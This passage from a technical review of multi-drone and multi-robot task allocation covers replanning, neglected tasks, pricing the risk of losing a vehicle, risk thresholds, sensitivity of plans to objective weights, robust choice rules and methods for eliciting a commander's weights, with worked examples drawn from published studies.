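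Even with all this switching, replanning raised CBBA's completion rate by about 10 percentage points over a plan fixed at launch. *CC-OPI*'s rate was another 9 points higher, at about 80%. But the simulated drones had unlimited endurance, so wasted flying only mattered if it made a drone miss a deadline. With real batteries, the advantage of replanning would probably be smaller.

A planner can also limit how much of the old plan it reopens. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*, by Buckman, How and Choi, considers a new task that appears after a CBBA team has agreed on a plan. If the drones keep all their tasks and bid only on the new one, they agree quickly, but a drone with a full list can't bid, however important the new task is. If they give up all their tasks and bid again, any of them can take the new one, but the auction may need as many rounds as the first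 time.

Their compromise releases only the tasks with the lowest bids. The auction settled these last, so the earlier awards remain valid and the drones still reach agreement. Releasing tasks at random would remove the guarantee of agreement. The team can release more tasks when the new one is valuable, and fewer when new tasks appear often.

Buckman and colleagues tested this in 100 simulations with 8 drones and 80 tasks, adding 8 new tasks one at a time. The partial version released 24 tasks for each new one. It needed fewer rounds on average than a full restart, and its scores were closer to those of a full restart than to those of a team that released nothing. Releasing the lowest bids across the whole team was faster than having each drone release its own lowest bids, which in some runs took as long as a full restart.

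Tasks with low weights or long waits tend to receive the lowest bids, so they keep returning to the auction whenever a new task appears. A steady stream of new tasks could postpone them repeatedly, even though each new plan includes them. The experiment doesn't test this, because all its tasks had the same initial value and it measured rounds and scores, not how long each task waited.

### Neglect by accident and on purpose

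Recent studies measure neglect in different ways, and some fairness measures do not detect it. Shakeel and colleagues use an index that compares the workloads of their rescue drones, where 1 means perfectly equal. They report about 0.97 for their method, against 0.90 for a greedy method and 0.76 for random assignment. However, the index would still be 1 if every drone worked equally hard in nine regions and none ever visited the tenth.

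A completion rate like the one in *CC-OPI* treats all missed tasks alike. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) instead counts missed deadlines separately for high-value searches and ordinary debris removal. Its methods keep support robots near the high-value searches in case they need help, which eliminated missed high-value deadlines in all but the low-uncertainty scenarios. With separate counts, a commander can see whether protecting the searches causes more missed deadlines in debris removal, which a single total would hide.

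Leaving a task undone isn't always a failure. A commander may list some targets only to occupy idle drones, and would not want ageing, which raises a task's priority the longer it waits, to pull a drone away from a radar to photograph one of them. In a short crisis, it may be right to drop everything except the top priority for an hour. And if a target's value decays because the target has probably left, a long wait is no reason to visit it.

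The weights alone don't distinguish these cases from accidental starvation. A commander who gives a task a weight of 3 may mean "do this later" or "do this only if there's nothing else". The commander could also give each task a maximum wait, and leave the maximum wait blank for tasks the team may ignore forever. A maximum wait is probably easier to state than an exchange rate between tasks, since it concerns one task at a time.

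If nobody has provided such limits, the planner can report which tasks have waited longest and why. A task that no drone can reach in time calls for a different response from one that higher-priority tasks have outranked for two hours. The software often has this information already. In *CC-OPI*, for example, a drone sends a message when it abandons a task it can no longer reach in time, which distinguishes that task from one that no drone has taken yet. But only the other drones receive this message, and the commander would need it too.

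## Putting a price on losing a vehicle

The drone planners so far have mostly assumed that every drone comes back. The missile formula in the first section charged the full cost of every weapon, because a missile never does. A drone may or may not return, so the natural extension is to charge its price multiplied by the chance of losing it. If a task is worth $V$, the drone has a chance $s$ of completing it and a chance $\ell$ of not surviving, and the drone's price is $c$, the expected score is

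$$sV - \ell c$$

Pongpunwattana and Rysdyk, in *Real-Time Planning for Multiple Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Uncertain Environments*, use a fuller version for a whole team. Their planner adds up the expected task scores, then subtracts a penalty for fuel and a penalty for risk to each vehicle. The risk penalty is the drop in the vehicle's chance of survival multiplied by a weight for that vehicle. A vehicle can complete a later task only if it survives the earlier ones, so danger early in a route lowers the expected score of every later task. The operator sets all the weights, including those for the vehicles.

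### The price at which the plan flips

Suppose a drone can do one of two tasks. Task A is worth 10, with a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of losing the drone. Task B is worth 4, with a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.05 chance of losing the drone. If $c$ is the penalty for losing the drone, the expected score is $6 - 0.5c$ for A and $3.6 - 0.05c$ for B.

| Price of the drone | Score of A | Score of B | The drone does |
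|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 3.6 | A |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.4 | A |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.3 | B |
| 20 | −4.0 | 2.6 | B |
| 80 | −34.0 | −0.4 | neither |

Task A offers 2.4 more expected points than B but adds 0.45 to the chance of losing the vehicle, so the plan switches from A to B when the price of a loss rises above 2.4/0.45 = 5.33 points. The commander's view of the two tasks is the same in every row.

The drone stays on the ground when the price is above 72. *A Dynamic UAVs Cooperative Suppressive Jamming Method with Joint Task Assignment* (2025) describes a similar effect for drones that jam radars, where the cost of jamming exceeds its benefit if the cost factor is too large.

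The chances of success and loss for task A add up to more than 1 because the drone can transmit its picture and then crash on the way home. Simon, Richley and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption in *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment*, where robots keep the reward for a site even if they don't return. They also describe an earlier model in which a robot has to carry its rewards home. Under that rule, A's chance of success could be at most 0.5, and the flip price would fall to 3.11 or lower.

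Prices can also divide tasks among a mixed team without any further instruction. If a cheap drone has a price of 1 and an expensive one a price of 20, the cheap drone bids 5.5 on A, the dangerous task, and the expensive one bids −4. The cheap drone therefore takes A, and the expensive one takes B, on which it bids 2.6.

### What a drone is worth

The obvious candidate for $c$ is the purchase cost, which ranges from a few hundred dollars for a small attack drone to tens of millions for a large reconnaissance aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper. The loss rate matters as much as the price. If an army loses four in five of its $500 drones on each flight, each drone costs an average of $400 per flight. A $20,000 drone with a loss rate of one in a hundred costs only $200 per flight.

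Purchase cost has two drawbacks. Someone has to set another exchange rate, to convert dollars into points. It is also the right measure only if the unit can replace the drone immediately. If the next delivery is a week away, the unit loses a week of that drone's work, which the purchase cost doesn't reflect.

The penalty for losing a drone could be based on the value of the tasks it could still have done. Suppose there are five tasks each day, worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, each needing one drone, and the drones complete them without further losses. A unit that is one drone short skips the least valuable task it would otherwise have done.

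| Drones before the loss | Price if the replacement takes one day | Price if it takes three days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |

If replacement takes one day, a unit with four or five drones should send one to task A, since the price of losing it is below 5.33. With three or fewer, it should choose B. If replacement takes three days, B is the better choice even for a full fleet. A fixed price can't produce this pattern because it stays the same as the fleet shrinks.

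Ride-hailing companies face a milder version of the problem, since their vehicles come back. *Learned spatial opportunity cost admission for ride-hailing with calibrated thresholds* (2026) defines the opportunity cost of a trip as the future revenue the fleet expects if it rejects the request, minus what it expects if it accepts. In one example, a vehicle would earn an expected $30.23 if the operator rejected an airport trip. Accepting the trip leaves the vehicle with an expected $16 from a return ride, so the opportunity cost is $14.23. If a forecast overstated the $30.23 as $36, the estimated opportunity cost would rise to $20, and the operator would reject the trip at a fare of $17 even though accepting it would be profitable.

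A military planner has the same difficulty with worse forecasts, because the price of losing a drone depends on next week's tasks and on how many drones the enemy will shoot down before then. The next section covers how much accuracy the plan needs.

### Drones spent on small gains

If officers set the price of losing a cheap drone to zero, a planner may risk the drone for a small gain. Suppose ten drones each have ten flights to make. A flight is worth 3 points by a safe route and 3.1 by a shortcut. On the shortcut, the drone has a 10% chance of being shot down after it has done its task. With a price of zero, a planner that scores one flight at a time always takes the shortcut.

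On average, each drone then makes only 6.5 flights. The team scores about 202 points instead of the 300 it would have earned on the safe route, and between three and four drones remain at the end. Although each choice gained a tenth of a point, together they lowered the total by a third. The early scores would be slightly better than a cautious team's, so the shortage of drones would show only later.

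Any price above 1 would prevent this. The drone's true value on the first flight is 27, because it has nine more flights worth 3 each. On the last flight, its value is zero if nobody needs it afterwards, so the shortcut is the right choice. A low price is reasonable near the end of an operation, or when there are more drones than tasks.

A planner that looks far enough ahead doesn't need a separate price for losing a vehicle. In *Team Task Allocation and Routing in Risky Environments under Human Guidance*, Castañón and Ahner maximise the expected value of completed tasks and put no explicit cost on losing a vehicle. A loss still lowers that expected value, because a destroyed vehicle can't complete the remaining tasks on its route.

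This changes the order of tasks A and B if the drone has time for both. Starting with A gives 6 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 7.8 points, while starting with B gives 3.6 + 0.95 × 6 = 9.3, so the safer task goes first even though the drone has no price. In general, the drone should start with the task that has the higher expected gain per unit of risk, $sV/\ell$, which is 12 for A and 72 for B.

Castañón and Ahner use this rule in a model where a vehicle that survives the trip to a task always completes it. If $p$ is the chance of surviving, the index becomes

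$$\frac{pV}{1-p}$$

Always choosing the task with the highest index is optimal for a single vehicle that can fly directly between any two tasks, if the risk depends only on the destination. With several vehicles or more complicated risks, the rule is a starting point for a search.

In one set of tests by Castañón and Ahner, three vehicles had 36 tasks to choose from. When each vehicle could make 7 moves, the better of the two methods tested scored 88 at low risk and 82 at high risk. With 20 moves, the scores were almost equal, at 112 and 111. Castañón and Ahner explain that longer plans leave room for less risky paths, whereas with short plans the vehicles go for valuable tasks despite the danger and collect less in total. However, the longer plans also gave the vehicles more moves, so the tests don't isolate the benefit of planning further ahead in the same mission.

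These plans were fixed in advance. On smaller problems with two vehicles, Castañón and Ahner also calculated the best possible policy for reacting to each loss as it happens. With nine moves, this policy scored 8% more than the fixed plans at low risk and 13% more at high risk.

An officer who adds a price to a planner of this kind has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If the plan already accounts for today's tasks, the price should include only what the drone could have done from tomorrow on.

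### Losses that affect the rest of the team

Some drones earn no points themselves but make others more likely to succeed. Suppose a jammer protects two strike drones, each with a target worth 10 points. Each strike has a 0.8 chance of success with the jammer and a 0.3 chance without it. Losing the jammer before the strikes lowers the expected score by 2 × (0.8 − 0.3) × 10 = 10 points. Losing it after the strikes has no effect on the score until the next mission.

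A relay drone that connects the others to their operators has a similar role. If there are two relays and either one is enough, losing one does not harm the mission, but losing both may end it. No fixed price per relay is right here, because a price of zero lets the planner risk both at once, and pricing each at the full value of the mission counts the same harm twice.

The formula in *Cooperative task assignment of unmanned aerial vehicles in adversarial environments* (Alighanbari and How, 2005) includes the effects that one drone's actions will later have on others. This matters most when a task removes a threat. Destroying an air-defence site improves the survival chances of every drone that flies past afterwards, and a planner that scores each drone separately would not count this benefit.

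The calculation is much harder when tasks can change the threats. Pongpunwattana and Rysdyk show that if no task changes the threats, and each task goes to one vehicle, the team's score splits into a separate sum for each vehicle. Each vehicle can then plan its own route and trade tasks in a market. If destroying a threat is one of the tasks, finding the best plan requires a central planner to consider all the vehicles together, a problem they describe as very difficult.

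### Limiting the risk instead of pricing it

A commander who can't name a price may still be able to say how much risk is acceptable. Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem*, turn this into a constraint. Their example is a team of robots delivering aid in a war zone. Each site $j$ has a priority $d_j$, and the planner solves

$$\max \sum_j d_j \Pr(\text{at least one robot reaches } j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(\text{robot } k \text{ survives}) \ge p_s \text{ for every } k$$

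In a small example with five sites, including the base, and a survival threshold of 0.75, one robot visits an expected 3.88 sites and returns with probability 0.794. A second robot raises the expected number of sites visited to 4.905.

Survival chances multiply along a route, so their logarithms add up, and each leg uses part of a fixed budget set by the threshold, much as it would use fuel. If the robot has a 90% chance of surviving each leg, it has an 81% chance of surviving two and a 73% chance of surviving three, so a threshold of 75% allows only two. This lets Jorgensen and colleagues use existing methods for planning routes with limited fuel.

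They plan one robot's route at a time and credit each site on it with the highest probability of reaching that site by any permitted route. The true probability is at least $p_s$ times the credited one, because every permitted route has at least a $p_s$ chance of survival from start to finish. If the method finds the best route for each robot under these credits, the team's score is at least $1 - e^{-p_s}$ of the optimum, which is 61% for a survival threshold $p_s$ of 0.95 and 53% for 0.75. In their simulations, the method came close to the optimum.

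With a threshold of 0.75, the planner would reject task A even if it were worth 1,000 points. Among tasks that meet the threshold, it ignores the risk of loss. Suppose a task C is worth 4.1 points, with a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.24 chance of loss. The planner would choose it over B for an extra 0.09 points, although C makes losing the drone almost five times as likely. A commander could combine the two methods, ruling out the worst risks with a threshold and penalizing the rest.

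The threshold also applies to each mission separately. A drone that flies every mission with a 0.75 chance of survival has about a 6% chance of surviving ten of them. The threshold would have to be 0.933 to give it an even chance.

Simon and colleagues use a planner that searches for plans that efficiently trade off expected reward against the expected number of surviving robots, and a person picks one. They set no price on losing a robot, and they drop the minimum chance of survival because they accept that one uncrewed robot may face much more danger than another.

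Choosing a plan from the list still implies a price for a drone. If one plan earns 20 points with 3.6 expected survivors and another earns 23 with 3.0, a commander who picks the second gives up 0.6 expected survivors for 3 points, and so values a drone at no more than 5 points, without stating that number. The list can also include efficient plans that no price would select, for the same reason that no weights could select the split between the two sectors. But the search is a heuristic, so it may miss some of them.

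### Harms that have no sensible price

Losing a drone means losing money and the tasks it could have done later. Other harms are harder to convert into points. For example, if enemy radar detects a drone, the enemy may learn where the drone's unit is or what the unit is about to do, even if the drone gets home undamaged.

*Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Planning for Heterogeneous UAVs in Contested Environments* (Stagg and Peterson, 2025) treats detection as a constraint for one aircraft and ignores it for the others. Expendable scouts look for enemy radars, and a high-priority aircraft then flies past the radars. The scouts minimise a weighted sum of three terms, which reward exploring new areas, locating known radars more precisely and staying near the high-priority aircraft's destination. The sum has no term for the scouts' survival, so losing one adds nothing to it. The high-priority aircraft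 takes the fastest route that keeps its chance of detection below 15%, with at least 90% confidence.

In 50 simulated radar layouts, scouts using the best weights found such a route 94% of the time, while scouts that swept the area in a fixed pattern found one 86% of the time. Stagg and Peterson chose the weights using the same layouts, so the four-layout lead may overstate their advantage. Twenty scouts found a route in every layout, and the true chance of detection exceeded 15% on three of the 50 routes, about what one would expect from 90% confidence.

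Adding scouts shortened the time needed to find a route, but the simulation doesn't include scouts being shot down. It therefore can't show how many scouts would be lost finding a safe route, which a commander would need to know before treating them as expendable.

The 15% limit applies at each point along the route, not to the whole flight. If a radar had ten independent chances to detect the aircraft, at 10% each, it would detect it at least once 65% of the time, even though every point met the limit. Minimising flight time reduces the total risk of detection but doesn't cap it.

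Danger to civilians is a stronger argument against using prices. If an officer sets the price of a civilian death at 1,000 points, a 0.1% risk of killing someone counts as 1 point, so the planner accepts that risk for any larger gain. A thousand such flights would cause one death on average.

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks aimed at civilians whatever the military gain, and a planner can represent this as a constraint, for example by excluding an area or a type of target. The law also forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it doesn't specify how much harm a given advantage can justify, so a person has to judge each case. Even a constraint on accidental harm requires choosing a number, because any drone could crash and a limit of zero risk would rule out every flight over a town.

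### Preferences the mathematics assumes

These proofs and worked cases are not evidence that a real commander prices the loss of a drone at 5 or 6, or has any stable price for it.

Suppose a commander risks a drone for a picture of a bridge in the morning and refuses the same trade in the evening, after losing two others. The two decisions may be consistent, since each remaining drone is worth more in a smaller fleet. The refusal may also be a reaction to the losses, one the commander would reject on reflection. The same formula, with a higher penalty for losing a drone in the evening, fits both explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence about commanders.

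## How far weights can be wrong before the plan changes

A commander may not need to settle on an exact value for a drone. In the example with tasks A and B, the planner chose B at any value between 5.33 and 72 points, so 10 and 60 give the same plan. If the commander is deciding between 5 and 6, the choice matters because the plan changes at 5.33.

*Sensitivity analysis* calculates how far each number in the objective function can change before a different plan becomes the best. The values at which the plan changes are called *breakpoints*.

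In the radar example, the four junctions score 12 in total, so the breakpoint for the radar's weight is 12. The officer's weight of 10 could be off by 1 in either direction without changing the plan. But if the right weight could be anywhere from 7 to 13, the officer can't tell from the 10 which plan is better, because that range includes the breakpoint. An error of that size is plausible, since the officer made the ratio up.

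The junction weights have breakpoints too. With the radar weight at 10, the radar plan ties with the current plan if one junction's weight falls from 3 to 1, or if all four fall to 2.5. Each of these ranges holds only if every other number is right. A radar weight of 11 and junction weights of 2.7 are each within range, but together they change the plan, because the four junctions then total 10.8, which is less than 11.

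### Why plans jump

A planner chooses from a list of separate plans, so raising the radar's weight from 1 to 11 doesn't change what the drone does, but raising it from 11.9 to 12.1 makes the drone spend the whole hour on the radar instead of the junctions.

The best achievable score doesn't jump at the breakpoint, however. It is 12 just below and 12.1 just above. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues prove in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems* (2022) that this holds for weighted sums in general. Each plan's score changes linearly with the weights, and the best score is the lowest of these, so only its slope changes abruptly at a breakpoint.

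Setting a weight slightly on the wrong side of a breakpoint therefore loses very few points under the formula. If the true weight is 12.1, the junction plan loses 0.1 points. The small loss would not reassure a commander who wanted a strict ranking.

### Ranges for whole teams

For teams in which each robot gets exactly one task, Liu and Shell's *Assessing Optimal Assignment under Uncertainty* extends Kuhn's method to find how far each robot's score on each task can change before the best plan changes. Suppose drone 1 scores 9 on a radar and 6 on a bridge, and drone 2 scores 7 on the radar and 5 on the bridge. The best plan sends drone 1 to the radar and drone 2 to the bridge, for a total of 14. Excluding drone 1's pairing with the radar and solving again gives a total of 13. Drone 1's radar score can therefore fall by 1, to 8, before the drones should swap.

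Finding every range for $n$ robots takes up to about $n^4$ steps, or $n^3$ if the robots share the work. As with the junctions, each range is calculated as if the other scores were right. An error in one robot's estimate of its own position changes its estimated distance to every task, so Liu and Shell narrow the ranges for such linked errors, using a rule of thumb tuned by experiment.

They used the ranges to decide when robots should act. Three robots had to drive to three places in a building, and some didn't know exactly where they were. Each of these robots calculated the chance that its distances were within the safe ranges. If any chance was below 70%, it refused the assignment and moved around to locate itself better. A run succeeded if the robots reached the tasks that their true starting positions would have given them. Each percentage comes from 20 runs:

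| Robots unsure of their position | Standard method, simulated | With ranges, simulated | Standard method, real robots | With ranges, real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 75% | 35% | 75% |
| 3 | 15% | 65% | 20% | 60% |

Twenty runs is a small sample, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. The extra sensing didn't generally slow the robots down. Robots using the standard method kept switching tasks as their position estimates changed, and usually finished slightly later.

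Clinch, Wood and Manzie (2023), in *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation*, appear to be the first to calculate such ranges for robots that take several tasks each. They analyse a sequential auction that aims for the smallest total distance. In each round, they split the gap between the winning bid and the losing ones so that the winning bid can rise while a losing bid falls. The auction's result then holds even if every cost changes at once, provided that each stays within its range. The gaps can be split in many ways, so they make the smallest margin as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

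Their small example has two robots, three tasks and an obstacle. The link between tasks 1 and 2 costs 4 and can rise by 5.60, more than doubling, without changing the auction's result. Robot 2's trip to task 3 costs 10 and can rise by only 0.02, because the next-best bid on that task was 10.05. When they moved the obstacle east, the cost of robot 1's trip to task 1 rose 9%, from 9.34 to 10.18, and the auction gave all three tasks to robot 2.

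In 1,000 simulations with 10 robots and 100 tasks, the auction took 6 milliseconds on average, and computing the ranges took about 760. The ranges are cautious because the method counts a change in the order in which tasks are awarded as a new result, even when the final routes are the same. A cost outside its range is therefore a reason to replan, but the new plan may be the same as the old one.

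These ranges are for travel costs, but an officer could convert them into ranges for weights. Clinch and colleagues note that the cost of a trip may be a weighted sum, for example of time, battery use and damage. Suppose it is distance plus $w$ times risk, and robot 2's trip to task 3 has a risk of 1. Since the cost of that trip can rise by only 0.02, the method can guarantee the result only if $w$ rises by no more than 0.02. This auction doesn't use task priorities, because the robots have to visit every task.

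Other work, including *Uncertainty Intervals for Robust Bottleneck Assignment* (2020), covers teams that judge a plan by its worst single assignment. *Sensitivity Analysis for Bottleneck Assignment Problems* (2021) notes that several older methods allow only one number to change at a time.

*Robot-Task Suitability in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Weiner and Korpan, 2026) compared ten formulas for scoring how well a robot suits a task, then altered the robots' recorded capabilities by 20%. Depending on the formula, the top robot stayed the same for between 65% and 90% of tasks. Whether the top robot changes depends on how much the scores move relative to its lead over the runner-up. The formula whose scores moved least, by an average of 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, kept the same top robot for only 65% of tasks, while the one whose scores moved most, by 0.018, kept it for 86%.

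The 90% figure probably overstates how stable the strictest formula is, because that formula gave every robot a score of zero on all assembly tasks and almost all scaffolding tasks, so the "top" robot on those tasks was just the winner of a tie. Weiner and Korpan also looked only at the best robot for each task, not at a complete allocation.

The choice of formula mattered more than the errors in the data. The formulas' agreement on the top robot ranged from 19% for laying bricks to 43% for lifting items, which usually went to a crane. Varying the numbers inside one formula leaves out this larger source of disagreement.

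### Choosing a plan without knowing the weight

An officer who can't narrow the radar's weight range of 7 to 13 can look for a plan that does tolerably well across the whole range. This is called *robust* choice, and it requires defining "tolerably well".

The *worst-case* rule selects the plan with the highest minimum score. The radar plan's minimum is 7, when the radar's weight is 7, and the junction plan always scores 12, so the rule selects the junctions. But if the officer is sure the radar's weight is 10 and thinks each junction could be worth anything from 2 to 4, the junction plan's minimum is 8 and the rule selects the radar. The rule favours the target whose weight is more certain, which may not be the more important one.

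*Regret* is what a plan loses compared with the best plan for the true weights. If $S(x,w)$ is the score of plan $x$ under weights $w$, the rule of *smallest maximum regret* selects

$$\min_x \max_w \left[\, \max_{x'} S(x',w) - S(x,w) \,\right]$$

If the drone goes to the radar and the weight turns out to be 7, the regret is 12 − 7 = 5. If it goes to the junctions and the weight turns out to be 13, the regret is 13 − 12 = 1. The rule selects the junctions.

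A third method is to sample many weights from the range and count how often each plan is best. The table compares the methods for the original range and a wider one, with samples spread evenly across each range.

| | Radar plan | Junction plan |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score, radar weight 7 to 13 | 7 | 12 |
| Largest regret, 7 to 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Share of samples in which it is best, 7 to 13 | 17% | 83% |
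| Lowest score, radar weight 7 to 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Largest regret, 7 to 18 | 5 | 6 |
| Share of samples in which it is best, 7 to 18 | 55% | 45% |

With the original range, all three methods again leave the commander's top priority undone. The regret rule does so because, with two plans and one uncertain weight, it always selects the plan that is best at the middle of the range. The middle of 7 to 13 is 10, which was the officer's initial guess.

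The range is also a judgement, which the officer made without asking the commander. If the officer had set the upper end at 18 instead of 13, the plan with the smallest maximum regret would have been to send the drone to the radar. If the commander meant a strict ranking, the range has no upper end.

Sampling also requires a judgement about how to spread the samples. Suppose the officer thinks the radar's weight could be anywhere from half to double the stated 10. The radar plan is best in 53% of samples if they are spread evenly from 5 to 20, but in only 37% if they are spread evenly over ratios, so that 5 to 10 gets as many samples as 10 to 20.

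Regret is more useful when a compromise plan exists. In the example with two sectors, splitting the day gave 4 hours of coverage in each. If the north's weight could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, sending the whole team to one sector could give a regret of up to 4, while splitting the day gives at most 3. The rule therefore selects the split, which sampling would never select because it isn't the best plan for any single weight.

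Botros and colleagues prove that, for a fixed plan, regret is a convex function of the true weights. If one weight is uncertain, the largest regret is therefore always at an end of that weight's range. If several are uncertain, it is at a corner, where every weight is at one end of its own range. With five uncertain weights, checking the 32 corners is enough to find the largest regret.

They also show that evenly spaced weights are an inefficient way to explore plans, because many of the weights produce similar or identical plans. Their method adds the weights that the existing set represents worst. In a test on vehicle paths with three objectives, three weights chosen this way left a median worst-case cost 8% above the optimum, compared with 16% for ten evenly spaced weights. *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (2023) also searches over weights to find different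 plans for robots that pick up and deliver goods.

### What hedging costs

Most robust planners for drones deal with uncertain facts, such as what a target is worth or how far away it is. *A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem* (Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How, 2006) combines two earlier ways of handling such uncertainty. Alighanbari's MIT thesis describes an algorithm that hedges against uncertain data and limits repeated switching between targets. It performed better than an algorithm that did only one of these.

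Hedging usually lowers the average score. Suppose one target is worth 10 on average but could be worth anything from 4 to 16, and another is worth 8 on average, with a range of 7 to 9. A worst-case planner chooses the second, which gives up 2 points on average to raise the minimum from 4 to 7. This may be sensible for a single critical mission. Over a hundred missions it loses about 200 points, and high and low values would mostly have cancelled out without hedging, unless the errors share a cause such as a faulty intelligence estimate.

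Taking uncertainty into account can also improve average performance. *Uncertainty-Aware Task Allocation for Distributed Autonomous Robots* (2021) runs several possible sets of robot positions through an allocation algorithm and combines the results into one plan. In simulations, this lowered the overall cost by 30% compared with ignoring the uncertainty. A planner that treats its best guess as certain isn't maximising the average score, so it can do worse both on average and in the worst case.

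Minimizing regret can also lead a team to explore more. Suppose a robot needs a resource that is certainly at a site 10 km away and may also be at one 2 km away. If it checks the near site first and finds nothing, the whole trip is 11 km. Under the worst-case rule, the robot goes straight to the far site, because 10 is less than 11. Under the regret rule, it checks the near site first, because that risks a regret of only 1 km, while going straight to the far site risks 8 km.

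*Min-Max Regret Task Allocation and Planning of Heterogeneous Multi-Robot System* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses regret for this reason. Even three unexplored sites give eight possible outcomes, and calculating the exact regret would require solving the whole problem for each one, so the planner uses an optimistic estimate that assumes every unexplored site has the resource. The planner drops a policy as soon as one outcome's estimated regret reaches that of the best complete plan so far. Liang and colleagues report that it coordinates thousands of robots in seconds.

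### Doubt about facts and doubt about preferences

The same algebra covers uncertain facts and uncertain preferences. Suppose a real radar is worth 20, a decoy is worth nothing, and the chance that a given target is real is between 35% and 65%. The target's expected value is then between 7 and 13, the same range as in the earlier example, so every calculation above gives the same answer.

The difference is that the officer can use a sensor to reduce the doubt about the radar. If the radar has a 50% chance of being real, the best plan without more information is to send the drone to the junctions, for 12 points. If the officer could find out first, the drone would go to the radar when it is real and to the junctions when it isn't, for an average of 16 points. The information is worth up to 4 points, so a second drone should skip a junction worth 3 to get it.

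Sensors can't help if everyone agrees that the radar is real and the question is how much it matters. The officer has to ask the commander, but doesn't need an exact weight. The plan depends only on whether the commander would give up the radar for four junctions, which is the trade at the breakpoint. Planning software could put that question to an operator directly. A commander who has never considered the trade may still answer differently on another day, whereas a second sensor reading would be of the same radar.

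Hedging also makes less sense for uncertain preferences than for uncertain facts. A plan that does tolerably well whether or not the radar is real protects the commander against bad luck, but a plan that does tolerably well for several possible sets of preferences may suit none of them, and the planner can usually radio the commander to ask. Liu and Shell's robots refuse an assignment and look again when their position is too uncertain. A planner could similarly hold back a plan and ask the commander when the range for a weight contains a breakpoint. It would ask about a radar with a weight of 7 to 13, but not about a drone with a weight of 10 to 60.

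## Studies of how people state the importance of objectives

A commander's answer to whether the radar is worth four junctions settles one choice between two plans, but a planner that scores thousands of plans needs a weight for every objective. Decision analysts have several standard procedures for getting these weights from people. The same person can give quite different weights under each procedure, even though the procedures look alike.

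### Value curves and scaling constants

The most thorough method is *multi-attribute utility*, which Keeney and Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook. Its simplest form is

$$v(x) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Each $v_i$ is a curve that converts an objective's level to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives* (Parnell and Trainor, 2009) describes this as the most commonly used model in the field.

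To draw a curve, the analyst asks for midpoints. Suppose the last target can be reached after 20 to 40 minutes. The analyst asks the commander for the time $t$ at which an improvement from 40 minutes to $t$ is worth as much as one from $t$ to 20. If the commander answers 30, the curve is a straight line. If the commander answers 35, because the first few minutes saved matter most, 35 minutes scores 0.5. The analyst can split each half again for more detail.

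Adding the curves makes sense only if the amount of one objective that the commander would trade for another doesn't depend on the levels of the rest. If the commander would accept 5 km of extra distance to save 4 minutes when the risk of loss is 1%, but not when it is 20%, no weighted sum of distance, time and risk can represent these preferences.

The condition is stricter when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a commander needs two bearings to locate a radio transmitter. One plan has a 50% chance of getting both and a 50% chance of getting neither. Another always gets exactly one, and each is equally likely. Both plans give each bearing a 50% chance, so a weighted sum scores the plans equally, even though only the first can locate the transmitter.

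For two objectives, Keeney and Raiffa's more general formula adds a product:

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\, u_1 u_2$$

With two objectives, the commander's utility can be written as $u = k_1u_1 + k_2u_2 + (1-k_1-k_2)u_1u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ run from 0 for the worst outcome on each objective to 1 for the best. This form requires only that the commander's attitude to gambles on one objective doesn't depend on the level of the other. To find $k_1$, the analyst asks the commander to compare a plan that is best on objective 1 and worst on objective 2 with a gamble that has probability $p$ of the best on both and $1-p$ of the worst on both. $k_1$ is the $p$ at which the commander has no preference. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ add up to 1, the product term disappears and they are ordinary weights. If a target can be located only with two bearings, each bearing is worth little alone, so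 both constants are close to 0 and the product term accounts for almost all the value.

Few commanders will sit through many questions about gambles, so analysts usually assume that the objectives add up and ask only for the weights.

### Swing weights

In *swing weighting*, the commander rates improvements in the objectives instead of their importance. The commander imagines a plan that is worst on every objective and picks the objective they would first improve from worst to best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the commander rates the other swings against it. Each objective's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings.

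The earlier choice between plan A (40 km, 30 minutes) and plan B (46 km, 20 minutes) can serve as an example, with ranges of 40 to 60 km and 20 to 40 minutes and straight-line curves. If the commander gives the time swing 100 points and the distance swing 80, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44. Both ranges are 20 units long, so a minute is worth 1.25 km, and the planner chooses B.

If the worst time is 80 minutes instead of 40, the time swing is three times as large, so distance should drop from 80 points to about 27. If the commander still gives distance 80 points, a minute is worth only 0.42 km and the planner switches to A.

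The *tradeoff procedure* measures the exchange rate more directly. The commander compares a plan of 60 km and 20 minutes with one of 40 km and $t$ minutes, and adjusts $t$ until the two seem equally good. If the commander settles on $t = 36$, then 20 km is worth 16 minutes, which is again 1.25 km per minute.

With three or more objectives, an analyst using the tradeoff procedure usually compares each one with a single reference objective. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) tested whether the choice of reference affects the weights, using 336 people choosing between apartments. The same people gave significantly different weights depending on whether the reference was the most or the least important objective. Using both as references reduced the effect.

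### Ratios of importance

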